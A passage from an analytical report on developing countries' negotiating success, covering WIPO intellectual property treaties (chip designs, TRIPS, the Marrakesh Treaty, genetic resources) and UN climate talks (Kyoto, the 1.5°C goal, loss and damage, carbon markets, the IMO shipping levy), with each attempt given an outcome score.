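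In May 1989, a diplomatic conference in Washington adopted a treaty largely on those terms by 49 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Japan voted against it. The treaty required only eight years of protection and let governments license a layout without the owner's consent. Five states had to join for it to take effect, but only Egypt, Saint Lucia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina have done so.

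WIPO members rarely vote on treaties. They voted on this one, but the majority gained little. Without the two main producers, the treaty offered little to anyone, and most of the states that voted for it did not ratify it. This case scores 1.

### Moving intellectual property into trade talks

In 1986 the United States, with Japan and the European Community, turned to forum shifting and began to press for intellectual property rules in the Uruguay Round of trade talks. In 1988 companies including Pfizer, IBM and Du Pont gave negotiators a draft agreement on behalf of American, European and Japanese business. According to GRAIN's *Negotiating IPR between coercion and dialogue*, the main question by 1990 was how far the final text would depart from that draft.

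Trade talks favoured the rich states because these states could offer or withhold access to their markets, which WIPO did not control. A country that disliked a WIPO treaty could ignore it without penalty. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators tied intellectual property to tariffs, textiles and agriculture in one package, and a government had to accept all of it to join the new World Trade Organization (WTO). Countries that held out also faced pressure outside the talks. In 1988 the United States put 100 percent tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. India and Brazil, which had led the resistance to including patent rules at all, gave way in 1989.

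The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments signed in 1994. Members must grant patents for at least 20 years from filing in nearly all fields of technology, including medicines. A member that fails to do so can lose a case at the WTO and face trade sanctions. Developing countries won extra time to comply, which disappointed American companies, and the least developed countries do not have to apply most of the agreement until 2034. Developing countries also kept "flexibilities", the agreement's term for legal room to make exceptions, including compulsory licences. A coalition at the WTO later secured a declaration confirming that they could use these for public health.

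Moving chip protection into TRIPS gave the two states that had lost the 1989 vote on the Washington treaty most of what they wanted five years later. TRIPS incorporated most of the treaty by reference, but left out its article on compulsory licences, raised the minimum term of protection from eight years to ten, and required innocent buyers to pay a royalty on remaining stock once they learned that the chips were copies.

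The eight attempts exclude TRIPS because governments negotiated it outside WIPO. Developing countries tried to block it and failed, which was their most damaging defeat on intellectual property, so the WIPO record alone makes them look more successful than they were.

### The patent treaty and the Friends of Development

In 2000 WIPO's patent committee began work on a Substantive Patent Law Treaty. TRIPS requires patents for inventions that are new, inventive and useful, but lets each country decide what those words mean. India, for instance, refuses patents on many slightly changed versions of old drugs. The treaty would have set common definitions, so countries with stricter ones might have had to grant more patents.

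Brazil and Argentina responded in 2004 by proposing a Development Agenda, under which everything WIPO did would be judged by whether it served development. Twelve other countries, including Egypt, Iran, Kenya and South Africa, backed it, and the 14 became known as the Friends of Development. They objected to any patent treaty that did not address their concerns and refused to let the United States, Japan and the Europeans limit the talks to a few definitions.

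The Friends also linked the Development Agenda to the patent treaty. At the 2005 General Assembly the industrialised countries, which WIPO calls Group B, rejected the chair's compromise on the Development Agenda. *New Committee For WIPO Development Agenda; Patents Reinvigorated* (New, 2005) reports that the chair proposed moving on to patents and the Friends refused. An American official said that no country had openly linked the two at WIPO before. The Assembly settled both matters the same night. The Friends got a new committee for their proposal, and Group B got a few days of meetings on the patent treaty.

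WIPO's patent talks broke down in June 2005, and an attempt to revive them failed in 2006 (New and Mara, 2010, *WIPO Returns To Substantive Patent Law Talks After 5 Years, With Balance*). Members suspended the patent committee's work in 2007 and let it restart slowly in 2008. In October 2010 they agreed to study five topics: exceptions to patent rights, the quality of patents, patents and health, the confidentiality of advice from patent advisers, and technology transfer. A developing-country official contrasted the deal with TRIPS, which he said "was rammed down our throats".

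The block succeeded, and members have still not adopted the treaty. But the treaty might have failed even without opposition from Brazil and the other Friends. At the time, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, while almost every other country gave it to the first to apply. Americans and Europeans disagreed on whether inventors could publish before applying. Group B governments have also pursued stricter patent rules in bilateral trade agreements, where the Friends have no say.

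### The patent committee in 2026

Sixteen years after the 2010 deal, the committee is still working on the same five topics. It had activities on them planned for its session in early November 2026, according to Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026), a report from the July meeting of the General Assembly. At that meeting, the United States complained that recent work had "only scratched the surface". It wanted the committee to return to aligning patent laws and to take up injunctions and damages. Brazil replied that members had long understood that the committee would not write rules, and Nigeria defended the committee's fact-finding role.

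On health, the European Union considered the existing rules adequate and the Republic of Korea was wary of further exceptions, while India, South Africa, Iran and others wanted more help with using flexibilities. Neither side can move the committee towards the rules it wants. The stalemate suits the developing countries better, because the treaty would have reduced their remaining freedom to set patent law, but it also means they cannot get binding exceptions there.

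### What the Development Agenda changed

The Friends also made their own proposal, which their opponents in Group B tried to send to an existing committee on technical aid. Instead, members collected 111 proposals from all sides and in 2007 adopted 45 recommendations and created a permanent Committee on Development and Intellectual Property. The recommendations, which are not binding, cover training and advice, rule-making, technology transfer, evaluation and WIPO's governance. This attempt scores a 2 because it produced the committee and its projects.

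In 2025 the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, concluded that the Development Agenda projects had done little to change WIPO's direction, though another document from that year gives a quite different impression. None of the projects deals with using flexibilities in intellectual property rules or with preventing the misuse of traditional knowledge. In 2010 the General Assembly told WIPO's other committees to report on what they did for the Agenda, but none of the standing committees has done so in recent years.

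WIPO's *Development Agenda Coordination Division* (2025) is more favourable. The agency's internal overseers counted 62 projects since 2007, which cost 42 million Swiss francs and involved 81 member states. WIPO had completed 43 and made 37 of them part of its regular work. The overseers also checked six projects, found all had followed the proper procedure, and decided a full evaluation was unnecessary for now.

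These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the overseers asked whether the projects were well run and the South Centre asked whether WIPO had become a different kind of agency. Six well-kept project files cannot answer the South Centre's question. The overseers acknowledged that projects rarely focus on impact because they are small. They also summarised a 2016 outside evaluation that found too little high-level policy discussion in the committee and too few indicators of impact.

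The budget was also small, at 42 million francs over 18 years. That is about 2.3 million a year, or roughly half of one percent of WIPO's current annual spending. One of the six projects cost 210,000 francs and taught governments how to write proposals for further projects.

The South Centre speaks for the states that wanted more from the Development Agenda, but independent work agrees with it on the early years. Deere Birkbeck's *WIPO’s Development Agenda and Development-oriented Capacity Building* found disappointing progress in WIPO's assistance during the decade after 2004. The Agenda may have mainly affected what members could negotiate. The South Centre credits the Agenda with encouraging the treaties on access to published works for blind readers and on genetic resources.

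The place of development work at WIPO is not secure. In 2025 the United States argued that the agency had no mandate for it. Members approved a new fund for development projects only after changing its name from "Development Acceleration Fund" to "Innovation, Creativity and Development Acceleration Program".

### Books for blind readers

Most books never appear in braille, large print or audio. Many countries allowed charities to make such copies without the publisher's permission, but usually not to share them across borders. A Spanish library for the blind could not simply lend its files to one in Nicaragua, so the Nicaraguan library had to record the same book again.

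In 2009 Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed a treaty that the World Blind Union had helped to write. The United States and the European Union offered a non-binding recommendation instead. Earlier copyright treaties had set minimum rights for owners, and publishers and film companies feared the precedent of setting them for users. The African Group wanted the treaty to cover libraries and schools as well as blind people, but agreed to let the narrower text proceed first. The United States accepted a binding treaty in late 2012, and the EU did so later.

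Governments adopted the treaty in Marrakesh in June 2013. It requires members to let approved organisations make accessible copies and send them to other member countries. Film companies got audiovisual works excluded, and a country may limit the copyright exception to books that people cannot buy in an accessible form. Twenty states had joined by mid-2016, and the treaty took effect that September. The EU, the United States and China have since joined, and the treaty now has more than 90 parties. An online catalogue that WIPO runs with libraries and blind people's organisations offers about a million titles.

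This attempt scores 4, the highest score of any attempt at WIPO. The EU and the United States changed their laws, and their libraries now send files abroad that they previously could not send. A strict coder might give it a 3 because no large company gave up much. Blind readers were too small a market to matter to most publishers, and few governments wanted to be seen refusing them. The African Group's wider demand for library and education exceptions shows how much these conditions mattered. It has been on the copyright committee's agenda since 2004, and members have yet to agree to negotiate a text.

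### The origin of genetic resources

Companies sometimes patent medicines, seeds or cosmetics based on plants from poorer countries, or on what local people know about those plants. In 1999 Colombia asked WIPO's patent committee to make applicants disclose where such material came from. Disclosure would help examiners spot inventions that were not new and help governments claim a share of the profits. Members did not want the proposal to delay another treaty, so in 2000 they created a separate committee for the subject.

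American and Japanese officials and the pharmaceutical industry argued that disclosure was irrelevant to whether an invention deserved a patent, and that a paperwork error could invalidate a valuable one. In 2005 the EU proposed a disclosure requirement with penalties outside patent law. The committee then discussed the issue without resolving it until July 2022, when the General Assembly unexpectedly called conferences on both genetic resources and industrial designs, the latter of which mattered more to rich states.

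The conference adopted the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge by consensus in May 2024. A patent applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource must name the resource's country of origin. If the invention is based on associated traditional knowledge, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or community that provided it, as Adams & Adams' *Uganda Ratifies the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources* explains. Opponents obtained a limit on penalties. A country must normally let an applicant correct an omission, and it cannot cancel a patent solely for failure to disclose, unless there was fraud. The limit also restricts some states that wanted the treaty, such as India, which would have to soften its law to join because its courts can revoke a patent over a missing or wrong statement of origin.

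Wend Wendland, a former WIPO director, thinks the treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge was one of the first to make developing countries "not rule-takers but rule-makers". His *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty* (2026) reports that 44 countries, most of them African, signed it, but only Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru had joined by July 2026. At that pace, it would reach the 15 members it needs to enter into force around 2032, although several other governments are said to be preparing to join. The Marrakesh treaty took three years to reach the 20 members it needed.

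None of the four is a large source of patent applications, and the rule binds only the patent offices of countries that join. According to ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026), the United States is also leading opposition to amending the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets inventors start applications in many countries with one form. Without the amendment, that form would have no place for the information.

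For now the attempt scores 2, for the committee that members created in 2000. It would rise to 3 when the treaty takes effect.

### The disclosure clause in the design treaty

A design right protects how a product looks. Rich states wanted a treaty to simplify applications by fixing a closed list of what an office may ask for. The African Group saw that this would stop its members from asking whether a fabric pattern or a carving came from a traditional community. In November 2014 it proposed a clause that would have obliged every member to require applicants to disclose such origins. Intellectual Property Watch's *New Proposal For Inclusion Of Disclosure Requirement In Design Treaty* (2015) reports that a year later the group offered a version that only allowed countries to require disclosure.

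Even the optional clause helped delay the conference until the 2022 decision. Group B argued that genetic resources were irrelevant to design. The final text leaves out genetic resources but uses open wording, according to Infojustice's *Developing Countries’ Accomplishments in the WIPO Design Law Treaty*. A country may ask for any information relevant to whether the design qualifies for registration, including on "traditional cultural expressions and traditional knowledge". This clause, reproduced in IPwars' *A Designs Law Treaty* (2024), covers only what the applicant already knows.

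Governments adopted the treaty in Riyadh in November 2024. By August 2026, Albania, El Salvador, Georgia and Saudi Arabia had joined, and Britain and Switzerland had signed but not ratified (Alfiorov 2026, *Georgia Accedes to Riyadh Design Law Treaty*). The clause scores 1 until 11 more states join, and 3 after that. A coder who counted every treaty from the day of its adoption would give a 3 to the chip, genetic resources and design treaties, which would raise the number of demands counted as changing a rule from two of the seven to five.

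### Drahos's claim of little influence

This record looked much worse in 2000, when the legal scholar Peter Drahos concluded in *Developing Countries and International Intellectual Property Standard-Setting* that developing countries had "comparatively little influence". He blamed "webs of coercion" maintained by the United States and the EU, both of which wanted strong global standards.

The evidence up to 2000 supports him. The bloc had obtained a copyright Appendix that hardly anyone used, a chip treaty that never took effect and nothing on patents, and then it lost on TRIPS. All five later attempts got something, and two clearly succeeded. But these are the well-known cases, and the later record would look weaker if it included the long effort on exceptions for libraries and schools.

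Drahos's explanation also helps account for the change, because the United States and the EU have not always been united. They differed on disclosure, and they now disagree about how much protection a broadcasting treaty should give. Coercion works less well inside WIPO, where a state can withhold its agreement, than in talks over market access, but it still happens. In July 2026 Colombia asked the patent committee to help poorer countries use their flexibilities "without any pressure". Third World Network pointed to the American government's "Special 301" reports, which list countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers inadequate.

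Developing countries have become good at blocking new patent rules at WIPO, and they can win rules that put little burden on large companies. They have not yet won a rule there that changed how a major pharmaceutical or technology company uses its patents. The genetic resources treaty could be the first, but only if the countries where those companies file most of their patents join it.

Table: the eight attempts at WIPO.

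| Attempt | Demand | Highest outcome level | In force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm protocol, 1967 to 1971 | Weaker copyright in developing countries | 3 | The protocol never took effect. The narrower 1971 Appendix is in force, with very little use |
| Patent convention revision, 1980 to 1984 | Exclusive compulsory licences | 0 | No |
| Chip design treaty, 1989 | Shorter protection and compulsory licences | 1 | No. Three of the five states it needs have joined |
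| Substantive Patent Law Treaty, from 2004 | Stop common rules on what deserves a patent | Successful block | Yes. Members have adopted no such treaty |
| Development Agenda, 2004 to 2007 | Make development a test of all WIPO's work | 2 | Yes. The committee still meets and approves projects |
| Marrakesh Treaty, 2009 to 2013 | Binding copyright exceptions for blind readers | 4 | Yes, with more than 90 parties |
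| Genetic resources treaty, 1999 to 2024 | Disclosure of origin in patent applications | 2 | Not yet. Four of the 15 states it needs have joined |
| Design treaty clause, 2014 to 2024 | Permission to require disclosure of traditional sources | 1 | Not yet. Four of the 15 states it needs have joined |

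## Consensus bargaining in the climate negotiations

Consensus helped developing countries block treaties at WIPO, but it mostly works against them in the UN climate negotiations, where they are usually the side asking for change. They have still won a good deal of negotiated text and some money there.

### How a climate conference decides

Parties to the 1992 climate convention meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. Officials work on the texts at a June session in Bonn and in the first week of the COP, and put disputed words in brackets. Ministers arrive in the second week, and the country presiding over the conference tries to write a compromise. In the closing plenary, the president reads out the title of each text, looks for objections and brings down the gavel to adopt it.

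The convention's draft rules of procedure include majority voting, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters rejected that rule in the 1990s. Governments have since applied the rest of the draft and decided by consensus. Under draft rule 16, an unfinished item goes automatically onto the next session's agenda, so an opponent can delay a decision by another year by prolonging the talks. On many items, delegates at the June 2026 session could not agree to send any text to the November conference, according to IISD's *Progress hard to find at 2026 Bonn climate change conference* (2026).

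The conference president has some discretion over whether an objection blocks consensus. In Copenhagen in 2009, Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected to a deal that about 25 leaders had drafted, and the conference only "took note" of it. In Cancún a year later, Bolivia objected alone. The conference's Mexican president adopted the text anyway and said that consensus did not give one country a veto. A president is unlikely to overrule the United States or China in this way.

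### The small islands' sources of influence

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) has no charter, regular budget or secretariat. Its chair's mission in New York coordinates positions, and outside lawyers have helped it draft texts since the early 1990s. The convention's rules reserve a seat for a small island state on the bureau that manages each conference.

Conferences usually run past their deadline, when the host is eager for a result. A small delegation that objects then can often get a phrase changed. It can also embarrass a larger delegation. In Bali in 2007, the United States opposed an amendment that developing countries wanted. Kevin Conrad of Papua New Guinea told the Americans to get out of the way if they would not lead, and they dropped their objection minutes later. Other delegations had already criticised the Americans, so his speech was probably not the only cause.

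Small islands produce well under 1 percent of the world's emissions, so their moral case is unusually clear. They gain the most from it when they win over richer states. Weiler's scores are consistent with this, since vulnerability raised a country's score but offset only part of the disadvantage of a small economy.

### Targets for rich countries only

The first COP, in Berlin in 1995, launched talks on a protocol that would set emission targets. Its decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for countries outside Annex I, the convention's list of industrialised states. The Group of 77 defended that exclusion for the next two years.

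The main threat to developing countries' exemption from emissions targets was a draft article that would have let them take on targets voluntarily. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), a textual history written for the UN, follows the article from draft to draft. The chair, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, wrote a detailed version in 1997. The Group of 77 asked for its deletion, fearing that it would be used to press the group's larger members to accept targets. Mexico and the Republic of Korea, which had recently joined the OECD, objected when the European Union suggested that the article would suit new OECD members. Estrada dropped the article in Kyoto.

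The idea had come partly from the small islands, whose draft protocol would have let any developing country volunteer. When Estrada reminded the conference of this, Ambassador Slade of Samoa, who chaired AOSIS, replied that others had used the proposal in ways the alliance had not intended.

The Group of 77 failed to get most of what it wanted in the design of the targets. It wanted a separate target for each of three gases, set for single years, with a 15 percent cut by 2010. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 instead set combined targets for six gases, averaged over 2008 to 2012, with a total cut of at least 5 percent from 1990 levels.

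A dispute over when the treaty would take effect mattered more than most of these. The final draft by Estrada, the chair, required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. In the last plenary, Canada asked for 65 percent and the Marshall Islands wanted to keep 55. Depledge records that Estrada ruled there was no consensus to change his figure, so it stayed at 55 percent. The United States produced about 36 percent of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions and later refused to ratify, so the treaty could not have taken effect with a 65 percent threshold.

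The attempt scores 3. The bloc won developing countries an exemption from new commitments, but the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol because the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty with such an exemption. Canada withdrew in 2011 without penalty. The exemption has since lapsed, because the protocol's last targets expired in 2020 and the 2015 Paris Agreement requires every party to submit a climate plan.

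### A 20 percent cut by 2005

AOSIS was the first among the parties to propose an emission target, before the Berlin conference had agreed to negotiate. Its draft protocol of September 1994, published in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994), required each industrialised country to cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2005. Only those countries would have to report on their policies. The 20 percent figure came from the "Toronto target", which a 1988 conference of scientists and officials had recommended for the whole world. Germany proposed only that industrialised countries hold their emissions at 1990 levels, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted in February 1995.

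Accounts of the Berlin talks differ. India Environment Portal's *Hedging on commitments* (1997) records that the islands' proposal failed to win the Group of 77's support. Down To Earth's *Despite Third World pressures, the Northern countries refused self-restraint* credits India with breaking the deadlock by proposing a revised version, with Chinese support. Both are probably right, since the oil exporters in the group would not back a cut in oil use, and India gathered most of the others around its own text.

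The number stayed under negotiation until autumn 1997, when Estrada's draft listed 5, 15 and 20 percent as options. Negotiators then deleted all three. The Kyoto Protocol kept the 2005 date in an article that required industrialised countries to show "demonstrable progress" by then, without saying how much. The attempt scores 1. The Berlin talks could score a 2, but they were a temporary negotiation, like the working groups on internet policy.

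### How 1.5°C entered the Paris Agreement

In 1997 the small islands wanted the Kyoto text to limit warming to 2°C and sea-level rise to 20 centimetres. Depledge notes that the EU proposed the same temperature limit. Estrada thought the subject could stall the talks, so he left it out.

Over the next decade, research on coral reefs and ice sheets persuaded the islands that 2°C of warming was too much, and in 2009 they called for keeping it well below 1.5°C. The draft treaty that AOSIS took to Copenhagen also asked for global emissions to peak by 2015 and fall at least 85 percent below 1990 levels by 2050. The Copenhagen Accord adopted 2°C, but it promised a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C, which gave the islands a way to reopen the question.

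The Cancún conference made the review official in 2010. Governments questioned scientists in a series of meetings from 2013 to 2015, and the final report concluded that countries should not regard 2°C of warming as safe. The island states could then cite a document produced within the UN process.

They also gathered allies. The Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of exposed countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, took up the demand, and by December 2015 more than 100 governments supported it. Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, had meanwhile been meeting privately with ministers from Europe and elsewhere, and during the Paris conference the group presented itself as the High Ambition Coalition. The United States joined in the second week, and Brazil two days later. The coalition wanted a mention of 1.5°C, a review of national plans every five years and a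 long-term emissions goal. Because it included both rich and poor states, opponents could no longer present the dispute as one between North and South.

The United States would not accept any text that exposed it to claims for compensation, and the Paris decision states that the article on climate damage gives no basis for liability. Negotiators widely understood the article and this exclusion as one bargain.

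Article 2 of the Paris Agreement commits parties to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Paris conference also invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, to report on what 1.5°C would mean. The panel's 2018 report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It projected the loss of 70 to 90 percent of tropical coral reefs at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let that year's climate conference "welcome" the findings, but many governments still adopted net-zero targets for 2050.

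The attempt scores 3 after six years, with support from the EU and eventually the United States. A strict coder could give it a 1, as with the ITU's phrase about geography, because a commitment to pursue efforts does not require countries to succeed. But governments measure their collective progress against the goal every five years, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the parties' primary temperature goal, in an opinion that followed a campaign by Vanuatu.

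It does not score 4, because emissions have not been in line with the text. The year 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). One hot year does not breach the limit, which refers to a long-term average, but that average is now close to the limit.

### From liability to a fund for loss and damage

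In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of AOSIS, proposed an insurance pool funded by industrialised countries to compensate low-lying islands for rising seas. The convention left it out. Small islands and least developed countries kept pressing the point under the name "loss and damage", meaning harm that people can neither prevent nor adapt to.

The Warsaw conference opened in November 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan had killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. Negotiators for the Group of 77 walked out of overnight talks on loss and damage. Governments then created the Warsaw International Mechanism, a committee that collects knowledge and coordinates advice but has no money to pay for damage.

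In Glasgow in 2021, the Group of 77 asked for a finance facility and got a three-year dialogue. Pakistan chaired the group the next year, a few months after floods had covered much of the country, and the bloc stayed united until the end of the conference in Sharm el-Sheikh. The EU broke with the United States and offered a fund for the most vulnerable countries. The United States accepted it in the last hours, with wording that again excluded liability. Governments agreed on the fund's rules in Dubai in 2023 and chose the World Bank to host it.

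Governments had pledged a little under $800 million to the loss and damage fund by late 2025 and had paid in roughly half. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that developing countries' unavoidable losses would reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The pledges total less than 0.3 percent of the lower figure. The fund's first round has $250 million and limits each request to $20 million. Nepal requested the full $20 million after its floods, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) put that amount at 0.7 percent of the floods' cost.

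The attempt scores 2. A coder who applied the rule on packages strictly would split the case and add a 0, because governments granted a fund but refused liability. It remains one case here because the fund replaced the earlier form of the same demand for money. Vanuatu and its allies have since taken the question of liability to the International Court of Justice, which found in 2025 that a state in breach of its climate duties may owe reparation. The opinion is not binding, but the islands could not have got such a statement from a COP.

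### Climate finance

In 2008 the Group of 77 asked industrialised countries for climate finance worth 0.5 to 1 percent of their national income, roughly $200 billion to $400 billion a year, on top of ordinary aid. In Copenhagen, Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, offered to help raise $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. Governments wrote the goal into the Cancún decisions and set up the Green Climate Fund to handle part of the money.

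Rich countries reached their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late, when the OECD counted $115.9 billion. About two-thirds of the public money came as loans. Donors decide for themselves which projects count, so nobody knows how much of the money was new.

The Group of 77 asked for $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance for the period after 2025. The Baku conference in November 2024 agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, or 23 percent of the request, and only called on "all actors" to work towards the larger sum. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what about $217 billion bought in 2024. Delegates from AOSIS and the least developed countries walked out of one meeting in protest, then accepted the deal. India objected just after the president brought down the gavel, but the decision stood. A year later the Group of 77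 still called the sum insufficient, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025).

This attempt scores 2 because of the Green Climate Fund. It could arguably score 4, since rich countries did pay more, but that depends on how much of the $115.9 billion they would have given anyway.

### Accounting rules for carbon markets

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a rich country could pay for an emission cut in a poor one and count it towards its own target. The poor country had no target, so nobody else could claim the same cut. Under the Paris Agreement nearly every country has a target, so two governments might both claim the same cut.

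The remedy for double counting is a "corresponding adjustment", which Article 6 of the Paris Agreement requires in outline. Suppose a seller emits 50 million tonnes against a target of 52 million, a buyer emits 40 million, and the seller transfers credits for 3 million. The buyer subtracts 3 million and reports 37 million. The seller adds 3 million and reports 53 million, which puts it over its target. The two reports total 90 million tonnes, the same as real emissions. Without the seller's adjustment, they would total 87 million.

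Small islands and least developed countries wanted this rule to cover every credit that a buyer used towards a target. Brazil wanted an exemption for credits from the new UN-supervised market, and argued that sellers needed an incentive to take part. Brazil, India and China also wanted to keep using old Kyoto credits, which the islands thought would flood the market with credits for cuts that had already happened. The dispute divided the Group of 77 and helped prevent agreement on these rules in 2018 and 2019.

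Governments settled the rules for carbon credits in Glasgow in 2021. A country selling credits must adjust its accounts for any that it authorises for use towards another country's target. It need not do so for other credits, which buyers may purchase as a contribution to the seller's own efforts. Countries may use Kyoto credits only from projects registered since 2013, which limited them to roughly 300 million tonnes out of a possible several billion.

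The islands also wanted the market to pay for adaptation and to cut total emissions instead of just moving them. In the UN-supervised market, 5 percent of new credits go to the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects such as sea walls, and the UN registry cancels at least another 2 percent. The islands and the African Group asked for the same deductions on direct trades between governments. The United States and the EU refused, and the Glasgow text only encourages governments making those trades to contribute.

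The attempt scores 3. The EU wanted the rule on double counting as much as the islands did, so much of that success would probably have come without the islands. The islands contributed more to winning the deductions. Governments completed the remaining rules in Baku in 2024 and have since argued about smaller matters. In June 2026, for example, the Like-Minded Developing Countries wanted the secretariat to point to budget information in existing reports instead of preparing a new note on the assumptions behind its budget (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

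### Reporting rules with flexibility for poorer states

A country's emissions total is an estimate that depends on which sources the country includes and how it measures them. Before Paris, industrialised countries sent in detailed yearly inventories, while developing countries reported less often and in less detail. The Like-Minded group wanted to keep two sets of rules. The United States and the EU wanted a single set, mainly to get comparable figures from China. The African Group and the small islands were more concerned about how a ministry with two or three specialists would cope with the reporting.

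At Katowice in 2018, governments adopted one set of rules, with relaxed versions of particular provisions for "those developing country Parties that need it" in view of their capacities.

| Provision | Standard rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | At least three: carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide |
| Most important sources, which need fuller methods | Those that make up 95 percent of emissions | Those that make up 85 percent |
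| Sources too small to estimate | Below 0.05 percent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower | Below 0.1 percent or 1,000,000 tonnes |
| Latest year in the inventory | Two years before the report | Three years before |

A country that emits 20 million tonnes a year can normally leave out a source of less than 10,000 tonnes if collecting the data would take too much effort. With flexibility, the limit rises to 20,000.

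Each developing country decides whether it needs the relaxed version of a reporting rule. It has to name the rule, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when that will improve. Expert reviewers check the country's report, but they may not question its decision to use the relaxed version. Least developed countries and small island states may also choose when to report and how much. A fund at the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, pays for training. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and about half of the parties had submitted theirs a few months later.

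The attempt scores 3 because the Like-Minded group lost its separate rules but the poorer states got what they had asked for. Rich countries gave up little by making this concession, since they cared far more about China's inventory than Malawi's. The design would also suit AI testing, where a standard could let a national laboratory with little computing power run fewer tests if it stated which ones it had left out and when it expected to add them.

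### The Pacific states' shipping levy

International shipping causes nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can decide by vote. In 2021 the Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands proposed that ships pay $100 for every tonne they emit. Ships emit about a billion tonnes a year, so the levy could have raised close to $100 billion a year at first. The IMO's 2023 climate strategy promised some form of emissions pricing but did not bind anyone to it.

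In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a weaker scheme, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16. Ships would pay only for emissions above a limit that tightened each year, which would bring in perhaps $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Pacific states abstained because they thought it too weak. Formal adoption required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting at a special session that October.

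Before that session, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to the Associated Press report *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (ABC News, 2026). Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Greece and Cyprus, which have large fleets, broke with the rest of the EU by abstaining. If four of the 57 had voted against the motion, the vote would have tied.

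The framework came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). In the first week of December governments postponed adoption again, although most of them, including the EU, China, Brazil and the small islands, still supported it. The closing plenary also approved a new outline that weakens the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline replaces two emission limits with one that would split in two at an unstated date. It also takes up an idea from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others to let shipowners invest in clean projects for a return instead of paying into a fund for developing countries. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

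In a statement attached to the outline, Tonga warned that the text only postponed the main disputes until the next session, in April 2027. Simon Kofe, a Tuvaluan minister, said his country might pursue the issue elsewhere, including at the International Court of Justice.

The attempt scores 1, for the wording of the 2023 strategy, because more than five years have passed since the first proposal. Adopting the framework would raise the score to 3, though the flat levy is lost. Voting also had a weakness here that did not appear in the ITU cases. The ballot recorded each state's choice, so the United States could threaten governments one by one.

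### Antalya and the American withdrawal

The 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, lasted from 9 to 22 November and was the longest COP so far. It failed to adopt its main political text, the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief reported that the EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft with no clear references to cutting fossil fuels or increasing finance. EESI's *COP31 Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter for the US Congress, counted at least 90 countries against the draft.

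Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the EU. They write for Third World Network, which generally sides with the Group of 77 against the EU, and they relied on unnamed sources for the private meetings. By their account, many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. The EU claimed that 130 countries supported its wording on fossil fuels, but Chatterjee and Kung counted more than 100 developing countries that did not. Whoever was to blame, vulnerable states were on both sides. Fiji and some other islands sided with the EU, while other members of AOSIS and of the least developed countries joined the Like-Minded and Arab groups in asking the presidency to leave out anything that lacked consensus. In Paris, the alliance between vulnerable and rich states had also included Brazil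 and the United States. In Antalya, the alliance could not get its own text adopted, though it could block one.

Governments adopted decisions on several narrower items, including the Adaptation Fund and support after climate disasters. They did not agree on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation or on reforming how the conference makes decisions. Under rule 16, the reform item moves to the next session.

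The United States sent no official delegation to Antalya or to the 2025 conference. Its exit from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. A United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date it also leaves the climate convention. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention (Carbon Brief, *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*).

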